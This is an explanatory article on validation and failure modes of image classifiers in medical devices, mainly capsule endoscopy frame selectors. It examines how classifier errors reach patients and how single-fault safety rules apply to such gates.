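# Validation and failure modes of learned image classifiers in safety-critical medical devices

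## Where image classifiers sit inside a medical device

An image classifier is a trained computer model that assigns an image to one of several categories, usually with a score for each. Medical devices use classifiers to find polyps in bowel video, screen retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and pick out suspicious cells on a cervical smear. Many devices also contain classifiers that sort images before diagnosis by selecting frames from a long recording, rejecting blurred pictures or identifying the organ in view. A classifier acts as a gate when its output determines which images later software or a clinician will see. Errors at a gate are hard to notice because the image that would reveal the error may be one that nobody sees.

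Capsule endoscopy shows the clinical reason manufacturers build gates, which are classifiers that reduce the number of images a physician has to review. The patient swallows a capsule containing a light, a camera, a transmitter and a battery. As it travels through the gut, it sends pictures to a recorder worn on the body, and a physician later reads the recording at a workstation. Doctors use it mainly in the small bowel, to look for a source of bleeding, Crohn's disease, coeliac disease or tumours. *Evaluating the Performance of the TOP100 Tool* (Devanand, Caranfil and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard examination produces about 50,000 images over eight hours and takes 30 minutes to two hours to read, which works out to about 7 to 28 images a second. The paper also cites evidence that a reader's lesion detection falls by up to 20% after a single recording.

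### From pixels to a decision

Most current image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which take an image as a grid of numbers and pass it through many layers of small filters. Early filters respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones respond to larger patterns. Developers set the numerical weights in the filters by training the network. They run labelled images through it, measure how far its output is from the label, adjust every weight slightly to shrink the gap, and repeat. Manufacturers often lock the weights before release so that the model does not change in the clinic.

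The last layer produces one raw number, *z*, for each category. A standard formula called softmax turns these into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network sorts capsule images by location, and its raw outputs for one image are 3 for small bowel, 2 for stomach, and 0 each for oesophagus and mouth. Softmax converts these to scores of about 0.68, 0.25, 0.03 and 0.03. It does not guarantee that 68% of images scored 0.68 for small bowel actually show small bowel, even though the scores look like probabilities.

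A rule turns the classifier's scores into a decision. One common rule picks the category with the highest score, which here is small bowel. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) document *De Novo Classification Request for NaviCam ProScan* describes this rule for a capsule-reading product. The other common rule sets a threshold, for example "flag the image if its score for *abnormal* exceeds 0.3". People choose the threshold after training, and changing it makes the same network, for practical purposes, a different test.

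In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images, 100 are abnormal according to the reference standard, which is the judgement or test result that a study treats as correct.

| | Truly abnormal | Truly normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as abnormal | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Passed as normal | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly abnormal images that the classifier flags (90 of 100, or 90%), and specificity is the share of truly normal images that it passes (855 of 900, or 95%). The 10 abnormal images it passed are false negatives, or misses, and the 45 normal images it flagged are false positives. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged images that are truly abnormal (90 of 135, or 67%), and the negative predictive value is the share of passed images that are truly normal (855 of 865, or 98.8%).

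Predictive values depend heavily on how common the abnormality is. If only 20 of the 1,000 images are abnormal, the same sensitivity and specificity give 18 correct flags, 2 misses and 49 false alarms. The positive predictive value drops to 27%, while the negative predictive value rises to 99.8%, even though the classifier still misses one abnormal image in ten. Overall accuracy is even more misleading, because this classifier gets 94.9% of images right, while a program that calls every image normal would get 98% right without detecting any abnormalities.

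Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. In the table with 100 abnormal images, if a lower threshold raises sensitivity to 98% and cuts specificity to 80%, misses fall from 10 to 2 and false alarms rise from 45 to 180. Developers often choose the setting with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which here is the original threshold (0.85 against 0.78). But the index weights a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity equally, regardless of how much a miss harms the patient. For a gate that removes images from view, the lower threshold may well be better.

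IDx-DR screens people with diabetes for retinal disease in primary care. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a page that reproduces the FDA's summary of the device, gives results per patient, not per image. The device flagged 173 of the 198 participants with more than mild disease (sensitivity 87.4%) and passed 556 of the 621 without it (specificity 89.5%). The positive predictive value was 72.7% and the negative predictive value 95.7%. The investigators had deliberately recruited some patients with poor blood-sugar control, and about 24% of those analysed had more than mild disease. In a clinic where 10% of patients have it, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of only about 48%.

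### Five roles, by the fate of a misclassified image

Two image classifiers with identical results tables can pose very different dangers, because the tables cover only the classifiers' outputs. The danger also depends on where the image goes next.

| Role of the classifier | Example | Where a misclassified image ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Discards images | BD FocalPoint, cervical smears | In storage, unread |
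| Ranks images and keeps a fixed number | Hologic Genius, cervical smears | Outside the gallery, but still on the full slide image |
| Routes images to another algorithm | Caption AutoEF, heart ultrasound | In the wrong algorithm, or in none |
| Rejects images as poor quality | IDx-DR, retinal photographs | Back with the operator, for a retake or a referral |
| Marks images and leaves all in view | GI Genius, colonoscopy | On the screen, without a mark |

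Discarding images is the most extreme of these uses. BD FocalPoint sorts whole slides of cervical cells by likelihood of abnormality. AACC's *BD FocalPoint Slide Profiler*, a 2008 product listing, describes a "Review" group, which the system divides into five levels of risk, and a "No Further Review" group. The manufacturer, BD, advertises that laboratories can leave up to 25% of slides, those with the lowest risk, unreviewed. If an abnormal slide is among them, the laboratory has no routine step at which a person would find it.

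Capsule endoscopy software discards images in a milder way. The Omni mode in Olympus's capsule software removes images that repeat the same stretch of bowel, and in a randomised trial it cut mean reading time from 75.1 to 27.3 minutes, according to the filing that Innolitics reproduces. The filing calls Omni mode an algorithm and does not state that it was trained on examples, but its role is the same either way. The software stores the removed images, so a reader could go back to them, but may have no reason to suspect that they should.

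A ranking classifier works without a fixed threshold. Hologic's Genius system scans a cervical slide into an image of more than six billion pixels, holding 5,000 to 100,000 cells. According to FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System*, the algorithm then fills a gallery with five rows of six cells or cell clusters, with six more per row in reserve. Whether an abnormal cell reaches the gallery depends on its score relative to every other cell on the slide. If a slide has hundreds of abnormal cells, only a few need to reach the gallery, but a single abnormal cell must outrank nearly everything else, including harmless debris that happens to score highly. Genius reduces this risk by showing the gallery next to the whole slide image, and its instructions direct an uncertain reader to check the glass slide under a microscope.

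Other ranking products give the reader less chance to catch the classifier's misses in ordinary use. According to a committee presentation published by the CDC (2012), a later FocalPoint model shows the reader 10 microscope fields and requires a full reading of the slide only if one of them looks abnormal. In capsule endoscopy, Medtronic's TOP100 keeps 100 frames from the recording.

When a classifier routes images to other software, its errors can affect the result before any person sees it. Caption Health's AutoEF estimates ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. An ultrasound study contains many clips from different probe positions, but the estimator uses only three standard views. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* describes a neural network that identifies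 those views and a separate quality score that picks the best clip of each. If the network mislabels a clip, the estimator may compute a plausible percentage from the wrong view, or a good clip may never reach it. AutoEF reports which clips and views it used and lets the clinician edit or reject the number, so an attentive user has a way to catch the error.

IDx-DR illustrates rejection for poor image quality. Operators with no previous experience of eye imaging take two photographs per eye, and the software can return "insufficient quality" instead of a disease result. In the trial that Innolitics reproduces, 64.7% of participants had adequate images at the first attempt and 19.7% needed three retries. About 96% eventually received a disease result. Among the 38 whose images still failed, 10 had more than mild disease, roughly the same proportion as among everyone else. A clinic that treated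 a missing result as a negative one would have missed all ten. The labelling therefore instructs users always to retest such patients immediately or refer them to an eye specialist, and the safety of the quality check depends on users following that instruction at least as much as on the classifier.

A quality check that sends the operator no message only discards images. AccessGUDID's *Us2.v1*, an entry in the US device database for another heart ultrasound product, states that several quality algorithms filter out poor images before measurement. How much this filtering matters depends on whether the user learns what was missing.

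GI Genius takes the live video from a colonoscope and shows the original picture with green boxes drawn over suspected polyps, as the FDA summary describes. A short, quiet sound accompanies the boxes, according to FDA's *Medical device aids clinicians in detecting potential irregularities during colon cancer screening*. A polyp that the classifier misses remains as visible on the screen as it would have been without the device. The remaining danger is that the doctor's attention may drift towards the boxes.

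One product can fill several of these roles, and a user setting can change which role it fills. For example, ProScan marks suspicious capsule images in the full video, but a reader can set it to display only the marked images, which changes its role from marker to gate.

### The device around the classifier

Some classifiers are part of software that is itself the medical device. AutoEF, for example, is a software-only product that runs on a personal computer, an ultrasound machine or a hospital's image archive. Others are part of a physical machine. Hologic loads the Genius algorithm onto its own slide scanner, and GI Genius combines hardware and software. The arrangement affects how much control the manufacturer has over the incoming images. Genius receives images from one scanner, of slides prepared with one family of equipment. The AutoEF test data came from nine models of ultrasound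 machine, though a single Philips model supplied 90 of the 186 studies. IDx-DR falls in between because it is software on a remote server but accepts photographs from only one named camera.

Every device has an intended use, which states its general purpose, and indications for use, which name the condition and the patients. IDx-DR, for example, is for adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy. The intended use and indications determine what counts as an error. IDx-DR may correctly give a negative result for a patient who has glaucoma but no retinopathy, and its label warns that it does not screen for glaucoma.

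Intended use also separates verification from validation. Verification checks that software meets its written specification, while validation shows that the device does what its users need in its intended use. (Machine-learning researchers also use "validation" to mean tuning a model on held-out data, which is a development step and gives a hospital no evidence about the finished product.) Caption Health did both with its clip selector, and the FDA summary reports them separately. In the verification study, the company compared the selector's choices with those of an expert panel, against goals of 80% positive predictive value and 80% sensitivity. The results exceeded 97% and 96%, but a verification study cannot show whether 80% was the right goal.

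The company validated the complete software, including the selector, on the 186 patient studies by comparing its ejection fractions with expert cardiologists' measurements. The root-mean-square difference, a measure of typical error that gives large errors more weight, was 7.21 percentage points against a limit of 9.2. In the earlier filing that Innolitics reproduces, 1.09% of estimates were off by more than 15 points. These figures combine any errors by the selector with the estimator's own, so they cannot by themselves show how much each contributed. The end-to-end test is still more informative for a patient than a test of clip labels, because the patient receives an ejection fraction.

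How much testing is enough depends on risk, which in device safety means the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a wrong output. The hazard analysis for Genius lists each hazard with its cause, probability, severity and method of control, and assesses the risk before and after the control is in place.

A classifier's role affects the probability of harm. For example, the 10 missed images in the table might each come from a different patient with an early cancer. If the classifier only marks images, and a clinician spots 7 of the 10 cancers without help, 3 patients go undiagnosed. If the classifier discards images, so that the clinician never sees these 10, all 10 patients go undiagnosed. The severity of the harm and the classifier's sensitivity are the same in both cases. In its summaries, the FDA rates the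 software of IDx-DR at a "major" level of concern, and that of AutoEF and Genius at "moderate". One likely reason is that IDx-DR gives its answer without any physician reading the photographs.

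## How a frame selector's errors reach the patient

When a gate stands in front of another step, a diagnosis depends on both. At least one frame that shows the lesion clearly enough to recognise (a telling frame) has to get through the gate. The next stage, whether software or a physician, then has to detect the lesion in what it receives. The sensitivity of the whole chain is the product of the two chances:

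$$S_{\text{chain}} = P(\text{gate passes at least one telling frame}) \times P(\text{next stage detects} \mid \text{gate passed})$$

If the frame selector passes 95% of lesions to the next stage, and that stage detects 95% of those, the system finds 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of all lesions. A third stage that also detects 95% of the lesions it receives lowers this to about 86%.

The vertical bar in the formula means "given that". This condition matters because developers usually test the second stage on its own, with images that never went through the gate. Multiplying two separately measured figures assumes that the stages fail independently. With two stages at 95%, the assumption introduces little error, because the chain must find between 90% and 95% of lesions. It finds 95% if both stages miss exactly the same lesions, since the gate then removes only lesions that the detector would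 have missed anyway. It finds 90% if each stage misses only lesions that the other would have caught. The chain can never find more lesions than its gate passes, so even with a perfect second stage it would miss one lesion in twenty.

### Many frames of one lesion

The first factor in the formula is defined per lesion, but most published tests of gates report results per image. A capsule often photographs the same lesion several times, so a gate can discard some of those frames and still pass one that shows the lesion. This repetition gives less protection if the gate's errors on those frames are correlated than if they are independent.

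If a lesion is visible in five frames and the frame selector misses 5% of frames, the chance that it misses all five depends on how the errors are related. If the misses are independent, the chance is 0.05⁵, about 3 in 10 million. If the five frames look so alike that the selector treats them all the same way, the chance is 5%. The same frame-level test result is compatible with both figures, which differ by a factor of 160,000.

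Real recordings probably fall between the two. Suppose that 4% of lesions are hard to detect, perhaps because bubbles cover them, and that the gate misses 80% of the frames of a hard lesion but only about 1.9% of the frames of any other. The average miss rate is still 5% of frames, but the chance of losing all five frames of a randomly chosen lesion is now 0.04 × 0.8⁵, or about 1.3%. That is about 40,000 times the chance if misses were independent. Nearly all of the risk comes from the few hard lesions, so extra frames of the easy ones would barely reduce it.

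*Reading of small bowel capsule endoscopy after frame reduction* (Oh, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested a frame selector whose errors were correlated across frames. The software scored every image for how much of the bowel lining was visible and deleted those that showed less than half of it. Two experienced endoscopists read 90 examinations, one from the full recording and the other from the reduced one, and swapped roles halfway. The software removed 40.6% of all images and 53.4% of the images that contained a lesion. It removed 10% of the images of blood-vessel lesions, 54% of those of bleeding and 65% of those of polyps. It classed bleeding as a poor view because blood covers the lining. In one patient with active bleeding, it deleted 99% of the recording, leaving 381 of 32,994 images.

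Oh and colleagues counted no patient who lost every lesion image. If losses were independent, this result would be very likely, since even a patient with only 20 lesion images would have about a 4-in-a-million chance of losing them all. Yet three of the 90 diagnoses changed. Readers of the full recordings reported a bleed, a polyp and an angiodysplasia (a fragile, widened blood vessel that can bleed), while readers of the reduced recordings reported nothing specific. Oh and colleagues attribute the three changes to the removal of significant lesions, which is hard to reconcile with their own count. A different physician did each reading, so ordinary disagreement between readers may explain part of it. The remaining images may also have shown the lesion too poorly to diagnose it, which is why the formula requires a telling frame rather than just any frame.

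### NaviCam ProScan: a gate inside the software

ProScan, the capsule-reading product that marks suspicious images, automatically selects which sections of a video to search for lesions. According to the FDA summary, the software has two main algorithms, each built on its own convolutional neural network. The first labels the part of the digestive tract in view as mouth, oesophagus, stomach or small bowel, and the workstation shows the result as a colour code along the video's timeline. The second detects lesions and draws boxes around them, but runs only on sections that the first has labelled small bowel. If the first algorithm labels a stretch of small bowel as stomach, the second does not run on it.

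The company tested the tract-site network on images from 424 patients who were not in its training data. Three gastroenterologists labelled each image, and two other experts settled disagreements. In the table below, the columns give the experts' label and the rows give ProScan's.

| ProScan's label | Mouth | Oesophagus | Stomach | Small bowel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth | 3,216 | 25 | 39 | 50 | 3,330 |
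| Oesophagus | 11 | 704 | 5 | 24 | 744 |
| Stomach | 5 | 10 | 17,215 | 306 | 17,536 |
| Small bowel | 2 | 1 | 48 | 2,986 | 3,037 |
| Total | 3,234 | 740 | 17,307 | 3,366 | 24,647 |

Experts labeled 3,366 images as small bowel. ProScan classified 2,986 of them correctly, a sensitivity of 88.7%, and assigned the other 380 elsewhere, mostly to the stomach. But the summary that gives these counts reports a sensitivity of 99.26% for the small bowel and concludes that every site scored above 98%.

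The table's axes appear to be the right way round, so the 11% figure stands. If they were swapped and the rows were the experts' labels, ProScan would have lost only 51 of 3,037 small-bowel images, or 1.7%. But the reported sensitivity of 99.26% matches 3,341 correct images out of the column total of 3,366. It can't come from the row total of 3,037, because 3,014 correct images would give 99.24% and 3,015 would give 99.28%. The figure for mouth images, 99.47%, also fits only the column total.

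The two sensitivities differ because they come from different decision rules. The table gives each image the label with the highest of its four scores. For the 99.26% figure, the company only asked whether each image showed small bowel, and chose the score threshold with the highest Youden index. At that threshold the network would miss about 25 small-bowel images instead of 380. The reported specificity of 98.36% implies that it would also wrongly accept about 350 images from other organs, compared with 51 under the highest-score rule. This looks like a good trade-off for choosing which images a lesion detector receives, since a stray stomach image can at most produce a false box. But four separate thresholds can give one image two labels or none, so a device that has to colour a timeline needs a further rule. The summary does not make clear which rule the marketed device applies.

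In its own test, on images already known to show small bowel, the lesion detector had a per-image sensitivity of about 95%. Multiplying this by 88.7% implies that the whole chain finds 84% of lesion images, while multiplying it by 99.26% implies 94%. Both calculations assume that the software judges each image separately, which ProScan does not do.

### How the order of frames repairs most errors, and makes some worse

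A later step in ProScan uses the capsule's one-way travel to divide the recording into four consecutive groups. The FDA summary does not name the method, but published research systems show how such a step can work.

*Seeing More with Less* (2025) describes a common approach, the hidden Markov model, which treats the capsule's true location as a hidden state and the network's label for each frame as imperfect evidence of it. Between frames, the model allows the capsule only to stay in the same organ or move to the next one. The Viterbi algorithm then finds the most probable path through the organs, given all the labels.

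Suppose, in a simplified example with ten frames, that the capsule leaves the stomach after frame 5, and that the network labels frames 3, 6, 7, 9 and 10 as small bowel and the rest as stomach. The labels for frames 3 and 8 are wrong. The capsule can cross into the small bowel only once, so the software looks for the crossing point that conflicts with the fewest labels. A crossing after frame 5 conflicts with two labels, and every other position conflicts with at least three. The lesion detector therefore still receives every small-bowel frame, even though the network mislabeled 20% of the frames.

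Full recordings show the same pattern. In *Small Bowel Detection for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Son, Eo and colleagues (2022) trained a network that labelled 88.0% of frames correctly when it judged each one separately. Smoothing its small-bowel scores over windows of 1,001 frames, about five and a half minutes of video, raised accuracy to 99.8%. In 40 test patients, the estimated boundary between stomach and small bowel was off by 39 seconds on average and never by more than two minutes. These patients had an average of about 4.7 hours of small-bowel video, so 39 seconds is roughly 0.2% of it. The FDA summary for ProScan gives no boundary error in seconds or frames, so its 11% error rate on images could correspond to a very small loss of video or a larger one.

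Son and colleagues also tested on favourable patients, because they excluded recordings in which the capsule never reached the colon or a person could not tell the organs apart. *Deep Learning-Based Real-Time Organ Localization and Transit Time Estimation* (Nam, Moon and colleagues, 2024) included incomplete examinations in its test set of 72 patients. The software, which also uses the order of frames, placed the entry into the small bowel within 15 minutes of the clinician's mark in 69 patients. In the other three it was about 30, 40 and 67 minutes late. Two of these capsules had stayed just past the stomach's exit and kept photographing it from the far side, which is probably why the software classified them as still in the stomach. Surgeons had removed the third patient's stomach. The capsule entered the small bowel after one minute and then sat in a blind pouch for about 50 minutes.

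Boundary errors are rarer than mislabelled frames but worse for the patient. A scattered error removes one frame of a lesion and leaves its neighbours, whereas a boundary error removes a continuous stretch, including every frame of any lesion within it. This type of capsule records two to six images a second, so a 67-minute stretch contains about 8,000 to 24,000 images. Smoothing therefore replaces many independent errors with a few runs of perfectly correlated ones, a trade-off that is good for most patients but bad for those with unusual anatomy.

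Disease itself can also move the boundary. In two of the 14 patients whose capsule never reached the colon, the software of Nam and colleagues reported that it had. They suggest poor bowel preparation and a capsule held up at an ulcerated narrowing as the causes. If a lesion detector had relied on that boundary, it would have stopped at the place where the patient most needed it. (ProScan's published table has no category for the colon, so it gives no information about errors at this end.)

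The effect of a late boundary also depends on whether the device keeps the images before it. Nam and colleagues built their software to tell clinicians where the capsule is, and a late message leaves the recording intact. In *Smart Video Capsule Endoscopy*, Bause, Werner and colleagues (2025) propose putting the classifier inside the capsule to save battery power. The device would discard images until the software indicated that the capsule had entered the small bowel, then start transmitting. In simulations with stored recordings, the median delay was 54.5 frames, but in two recordings the software recognised the small bowel about 2,000 frames late. In a patient, those images would have been permanently lost. In two other recordings, transmission would have started more than 4,000 frames early, which uses extra battery power but loses no images. Designers could accept more early starts in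 return for fewer late ones.

In its summary for ProScan, the FDA called the risks of tract-site recognition minimal, but it also stated that images wrongly placed outside the small bowel might receive no AI reading. Its table of risks to health lists this failure, with delayed treatment as the consequence. The two statements are compatible if the clinician reviews the entire video, as the instructions require, because a misplaced image still appears on the screen, though without a box. They are harder to reconcile if the clinician displays only the marked images. The ARTIC trial, the main clinical study of ProScan, did not evaluate tract-site recognition, and the FDA required the company to test it after the product went on sale.

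### TOP100: a gate that keeps 100 frames

With Medtronic's TOP100, a human reader marks the first image of the small bowel and the first image of the colon, as described in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-aided capsule endoscopy (TOP100)* (Giordano, Escapa and colleagues, 2023). The tool then picks the 100 frames in between that it rates most likely to contain something important, and the reader accepts or rejects each one. In a recording of about 50,000 images, that is one frame in 500.

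Devanand and colleagues compared full reading with TOP100 in 1,374 examinations performed at a hospital in Sheffield from 2023 to 2025. Expert readers had already reported every recording in the ordinary way. Another expert, who did not know those reports, then reviewed only the 100 selected frames. Diagnostic yield, the share of examinations with a finding that accounted for the patient's problem, was 36.0% with full reading and 27.5% with TOP100. TOP100 therefore produced about 117 fewer diagnoses, a loss of nearly a quarter of those made by full reading.

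Giordano and colleagues had reported much better results in Barcelona, in 111 patients with recent visible bleeding. Both studies used full reading as the reference standard, and their results compare as follows.

| Finding | Sensitivity, Sheffield | Sensitivity, Barcelona |
|---|---|---|
| Active bleeding | 64.0% | 100% (12 of 12) |
| Angiodysplasia | 58.2% | 97.7% (44 of 45) |
| Ulcers | 55.3% | 76.5% (13 of 17) |
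| Erosions | 43.1% | 75.0% (3 of 4) |
| Strictures (narrowed segments) | 38.6% | Not reported |
| Atrophy (wasting of the lining) | 36.3% | Not reported |
| Tumours and polyps | 20.2% | Not reported |
| Bulges | 8.8% | Not reported |

The results for active bleeding conflict less than they seem to, because twelve detections out of twelve are compatible with a true sensitivity as low as about 74%, and the Sheffield confidence interval reaches 77%. The gap for angiodysplasia is too wide to be due to chance, but differences between the patients may explain part of it. In Barcelona, 45 patients had 207 angiodysplasias between them, so the tool could miss several in one patient and still count as having detected the disease. The investigators there also excluded incomplete examinations. In Sheffield, about half the patients had known or suspected inflammatory bowel disease, and the tool's sensitivity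 for active bleeding was higher, at 72.7%, among the 94 with visible bleeding.

The ranking of the lesions is more informative than any single figure. Giordano and colleagues infer from their own and earlier results that TOP100 mainly responds to red lesions. The Sheffield figures fit that idea, since bleeding and dilated vessels came out best and pale growths near the bottom. The tool and its reader together missed atrophy in almost two thirds of the affected examinations, even though it usually affects long stretches of bowel and so appears in a great many frames. Atrophy ought to be hard to miss if each frame were missed independently of the others, but a selector that does not respond to a pale, flattened lining will pass over it however many frames show it. The tool may also have selected some frames showing atrophy that the reader could not recognise from a single still picture.

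The Sheffield percentages imply that full reading found tumours or polyps in 84 examinations and that the TOP100 reader found them in 17 of those. Tumours were rare enough that the negative predictive value was still 95.0%. In Barcelona, where most patients had a high-risk lesion, 8 of the 35 patients the TOP100 reader cleared had one. Giordano and colleagues conclude that a negative TOP100 review needs a conventional reading afterwards, which removes the time saved for those patients.

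The Sheffield study is retrospective, comes from one centre, and treats the standard reading as correct. If the first reader overlooked a lesion that TOP100 displayed, the study counted it as a false alarm. Different people did the two readings, so the misses combine the selector's errors with the second reader's. By the chain formula, the selector passed a frame showing the bleed in 64% of the bleeding examinations if the reader recognised every bleed among the 100 frames, and in 71% if the reader recognised 90% of them. Separating the two kinds of error would require checking whether each missed lesion appeared among the 100 frames, and neither study reports doing so. Still, reader disagreement is unlikely to explain why the tool found most of the bleeding but only a fifth of the tumours.

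### Marking the video instead of cutting it

A manufacturer can do without a frame selector by having the model mark suspicious areas on the full recording. Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, tested such a model, the open-source SEE-AI, on 249 examinations from six Japanese hospitals. Two endoscopists each read about half the recordings with boxes drawn on the video and the other half without, and they still had to review the entire small bowel when boxes were shown. They found 98.8% of 1,550 lesions with the boxes and 86.4% without them. Mean reading time fell from 17.9 to 13.7 minutes with the boxes.

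SEE-AI flags any area with a confidence score of at least 0.1. Its developers could set the threshold that low because a false box does not hide anything. The system drew about 1,470 boxes per examination, 63% of them on something other than a confirmed lesion. A selector limited to 100 frames cannot be this inclusive, because every harmless frame it keeps takes the place of one that might matter. SEE-AI's approach saves less time, however. It cut about four minutes per examination, whereas the TOP100 readers in Barcelona needed a median of 1.9 minutes instead of 23.

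These percentages do not show that SEE-AI is a better detector than TOP100, because the Japanese study counted individual lesions, including minor ones, while the Sheffield study counted examinations. The Japanese study's reference standard also came from the two readings it compared, with a third endoscopist settling disagreements, so any lesion missed in both is absent from the data. Both readings found 1,321 lesions, the assisted reading alone found 211 and the conventional reading alone found 18. If the two readings missed lesions independently, both missed about three (18 × 211 / 1,321). But Miyazono and colleagues report that the lesions missed with assistance often lay behind bubbles or debris or at the edge of the picture, where people also have trouble seeing them, so the true number is probably higher.

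One detail of the study weakens the contrast between marking and cutting. Readers using SEE-AI reviewed the whole video, but every lesion they recorded already had a box around it. The model may have left very little else to find. The result could also be the same if readers had stopped searching outside the boxes and had not really examined the unmarked video.

An imperfect frame selector can still help patients, because people who read full recordings also miss lesions. It improves on full reading whenever the selector and reader together have a higher sensitivity than a reader who sees every frame. Suppose a reader finds 85% of lesions in a full recording and, with fewer images and less fatigue, 95% of those that appear in a shortened one. The selector then improves sensitivity if it keeps at least one frame that shows the lesion for more than 0.85 / 0.95, or about 89%, of lesions.

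*AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy* (Mushtaq, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a selector that seems to meet that standard. Software for the MiroCam capsule, which has a camera at each end, cut the average number of images for review from about 96,700 to 15,400 in 242 British patients. Two experts who read every recording in full found a diagnosis in 128 of them. Standard reading missed 14.8% of these diagnoses and AI-assisted reading missed 4.7%. Because assisted readers saw only the images the software kept, it must have kept a telling frame for at least 95% of the patients with a diagnosis. It kept about one image in six, a far less drastic cut than TOP100's. The comparison is weakened because the assisted readings always came second, weeks to months after the first, so some readers may have remembered a video. The paper also gives standard reading a sensitivity of 96.5%, which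 is hard to reconcile with missing 14.8% of diagnoses. That figure may have been swapped with the specificity, which is reported as 85.3%.

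## When one classifier is a single point of failure

The MiroCam software kept a diagnostically useful frame for at least 95% of the patients with a diagnosis. For any others, the outcome depends on whether something else in the device or the clinic can still find the lesion. If nothing can, the software is a single point of failure, a component whose failure alone can lead to harm because no independent check catches it.

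Whether a component is a single point of failure depends on its position in the system, not on its quality. MedTech Intelligence's *Legal and Normative Requirements* gives the example of an incubator for newborns, in which a control unit holds the temperature steady. If nothing else prevents overheating, the control unit is a single point of failure, however rarely it fails. If the manufacturer adds a separate cut-off that disconnects the heater above a set temperature, a control unit that fails every week is a weak component but not a single point of failure, because the cut-off still protects the baby. If the cut-off breaks while the control unit works normally, the incubator is in a single fault condition, because one protective measure has failed but no harm has followed yet. If both parts rely on the same temperature sensor, one bad sensor can disable both, which is a common-cause failure.

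A broken cut-off has no visible effect until the control unit also fails. Engineers call this a latent fault, and a gate's safeguards can have one too. The usual safeguard for capsule software is a physician who looks through the full recording. If the physicians at a hospital have gradually stopped doing so, that safeguard has failed. Nobody is likely to notice until the software removes images of a lesion, and they may not notice even then.

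### The argument and its premises

The case for treating a gate as a single point of failure has five premises:

1. The gate decides what everything downstream sees.
2. Its misses look like normal results.
3. No independent path recovers a discarded image in time.
4. A miss can contribute to serious harm.
5. Nobody can show that its failure rate is negligible.

If all five premises hold, designers should assume that the gate will fail and provide a control outside it. Each premise is a claim about a particular device in a particular use, so any of them can be false.

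Many gating classifiers do not fully control which images readers can see, because the software, like Olympus's, keeps the whole recording. The classifier is therefore not a single point of failure in clinics where readers routinely go back to the removed images. In other clinics the stored images help little, because the image most likely to make a reader check them would have been among those removed. Whether ProScan is a single point of failure depends on the display setting, so the manufacturer has to assess each display mode separately.

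Some failures are also easy to see. IDx-DR reports insufficient image quality, and a reader who receives only 1% of a capsule recording would presumably notice. Smaller losses are harder to detect. TOP100 always selects 100 images, so the reader gets the same kind of display from a healthy patient as from one whose tumour ranked 101st. Hospital-wide totals may not reveal the loss either. In Sheffield, full reading found tumours or polyps in about 6% of examinations, and the TOP100 reader found them in about 1%, but a hospital that had used only TOP100 would have had little reason to think 1% was low.

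Later care can correct a false negative. A patient who keeps bleeding becomes anaemic, comes back and has another test. That may be soon enough for a slow bleed, but a tumour can grow in the meantime, and the doctor may wait longer because of the negative result. The assumption that later care will correct the error therefore needs a time limit, which depends on the disease. Engineers similarly estimate how long a device can run with one fault before they must expect a second, and they require the device to detect the first within that period. The recovery path must also be independent of the gate. A second physician who reads the same 100 frames can correct the first one's oversight, but cannot recover a frame that neither of them received.

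Most discarded frames harm nobody, and a gate that leaves readers less tired may prevent more misses than it causes. These are good reasons to use the gate, but the device may still need a second safeguard, because the patients who benefit from alert readers are not the ones harmed when the gate discards frames showing their lesions. The premise that a classifier's errors can harm patients does fail for some classifiers, such as one that only picks an attractive picture for the front page of a report.

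Developers can measure a classifier's miss rate directly on labelled images, a possible advantage over ordinary software, but the measured rates are far from negligible. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy for medical device manufacturers, suggests that manufacturers can assume at most one defect in 100 uses of well-tested new software, and cites a target of one failure in a billion operating hours for civil aviation. A classifier that misses 5% of lesions does not meet even the first figure. Its measured rate also applies only to images like those in the test, and a small test cannot rule out a much higher true rate.

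The argument also supports a second check on human readers. Most clinics have only one reader per capsule, and a lone reader can meet all five premises. Standard reading in the MiroCam study missed 14.8% of diagnoses, and nobody would have known without further readings. A capsule also has only one battery, but a dead battery is easy to deal with because the recording visibly stops. A gate adds a problem of scale, because every hospital that installs the same network gets the same blind spots, whereas readers differ in theirs.

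### What the safety rules say

IEC 60601-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, requires equipment to be "single fault safe". This means the equipment must remain free of unacceptable risk under single fault conditions throughout its expected service life. The Johner Institute quotes a definition of a single fault condition as one in which a single measure for reducing a risk has failed or a single abnormal condition is present.

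Clause 4.7 of the standard offers manufacturers more than one way to comply, which the testing company Intertek summarises in *Single Fault Condition* (2011). Equipment may rely on a single protective measure if that measure has a negligible probability of failing. Otherwise it needs a second measure, and either the first fault must be detected before the second measure fails, or the second measure must have a negligible probability of failing during the equipment's service life. A gate that misses 5% of lesions does not have a negligible probability of failing, so it needs a second measure.

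According to Intertek, if the failure of any one component could lead to a hazardous situation, the test has to simulate that failure, physically or theoretically, one fault at a time. For a capsule gate, a laboratory could take recordings with known lesions, remove every lesion frame from the set that the gate passes on, and give the remaining frames to readers who have their usual clinical information and access to the stored video. The share of patients who still receive the right diagnosis measures how much protection exists outside the gate. If that share is close to zero, the gate is a single point of failure.

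These rules suit hardware better than neural networks. Typical single faults are a short circuit across insulation or a failed temperature sensor. MedTech Intelligence notes that single faults can also occur in software, but that the standard does not specify how to implement or test single-fault safety. A later clarification, IEC's *Interpretation Sheet 1* (2021), requires manufacturers to identify the clinical functions that matter and set performance limits for them in both normal condition and single fault condition. If performance beyond those limits would create unacceptable risk, the function counts as "essential performance", and the manufacturer must control the risk in both conditions.

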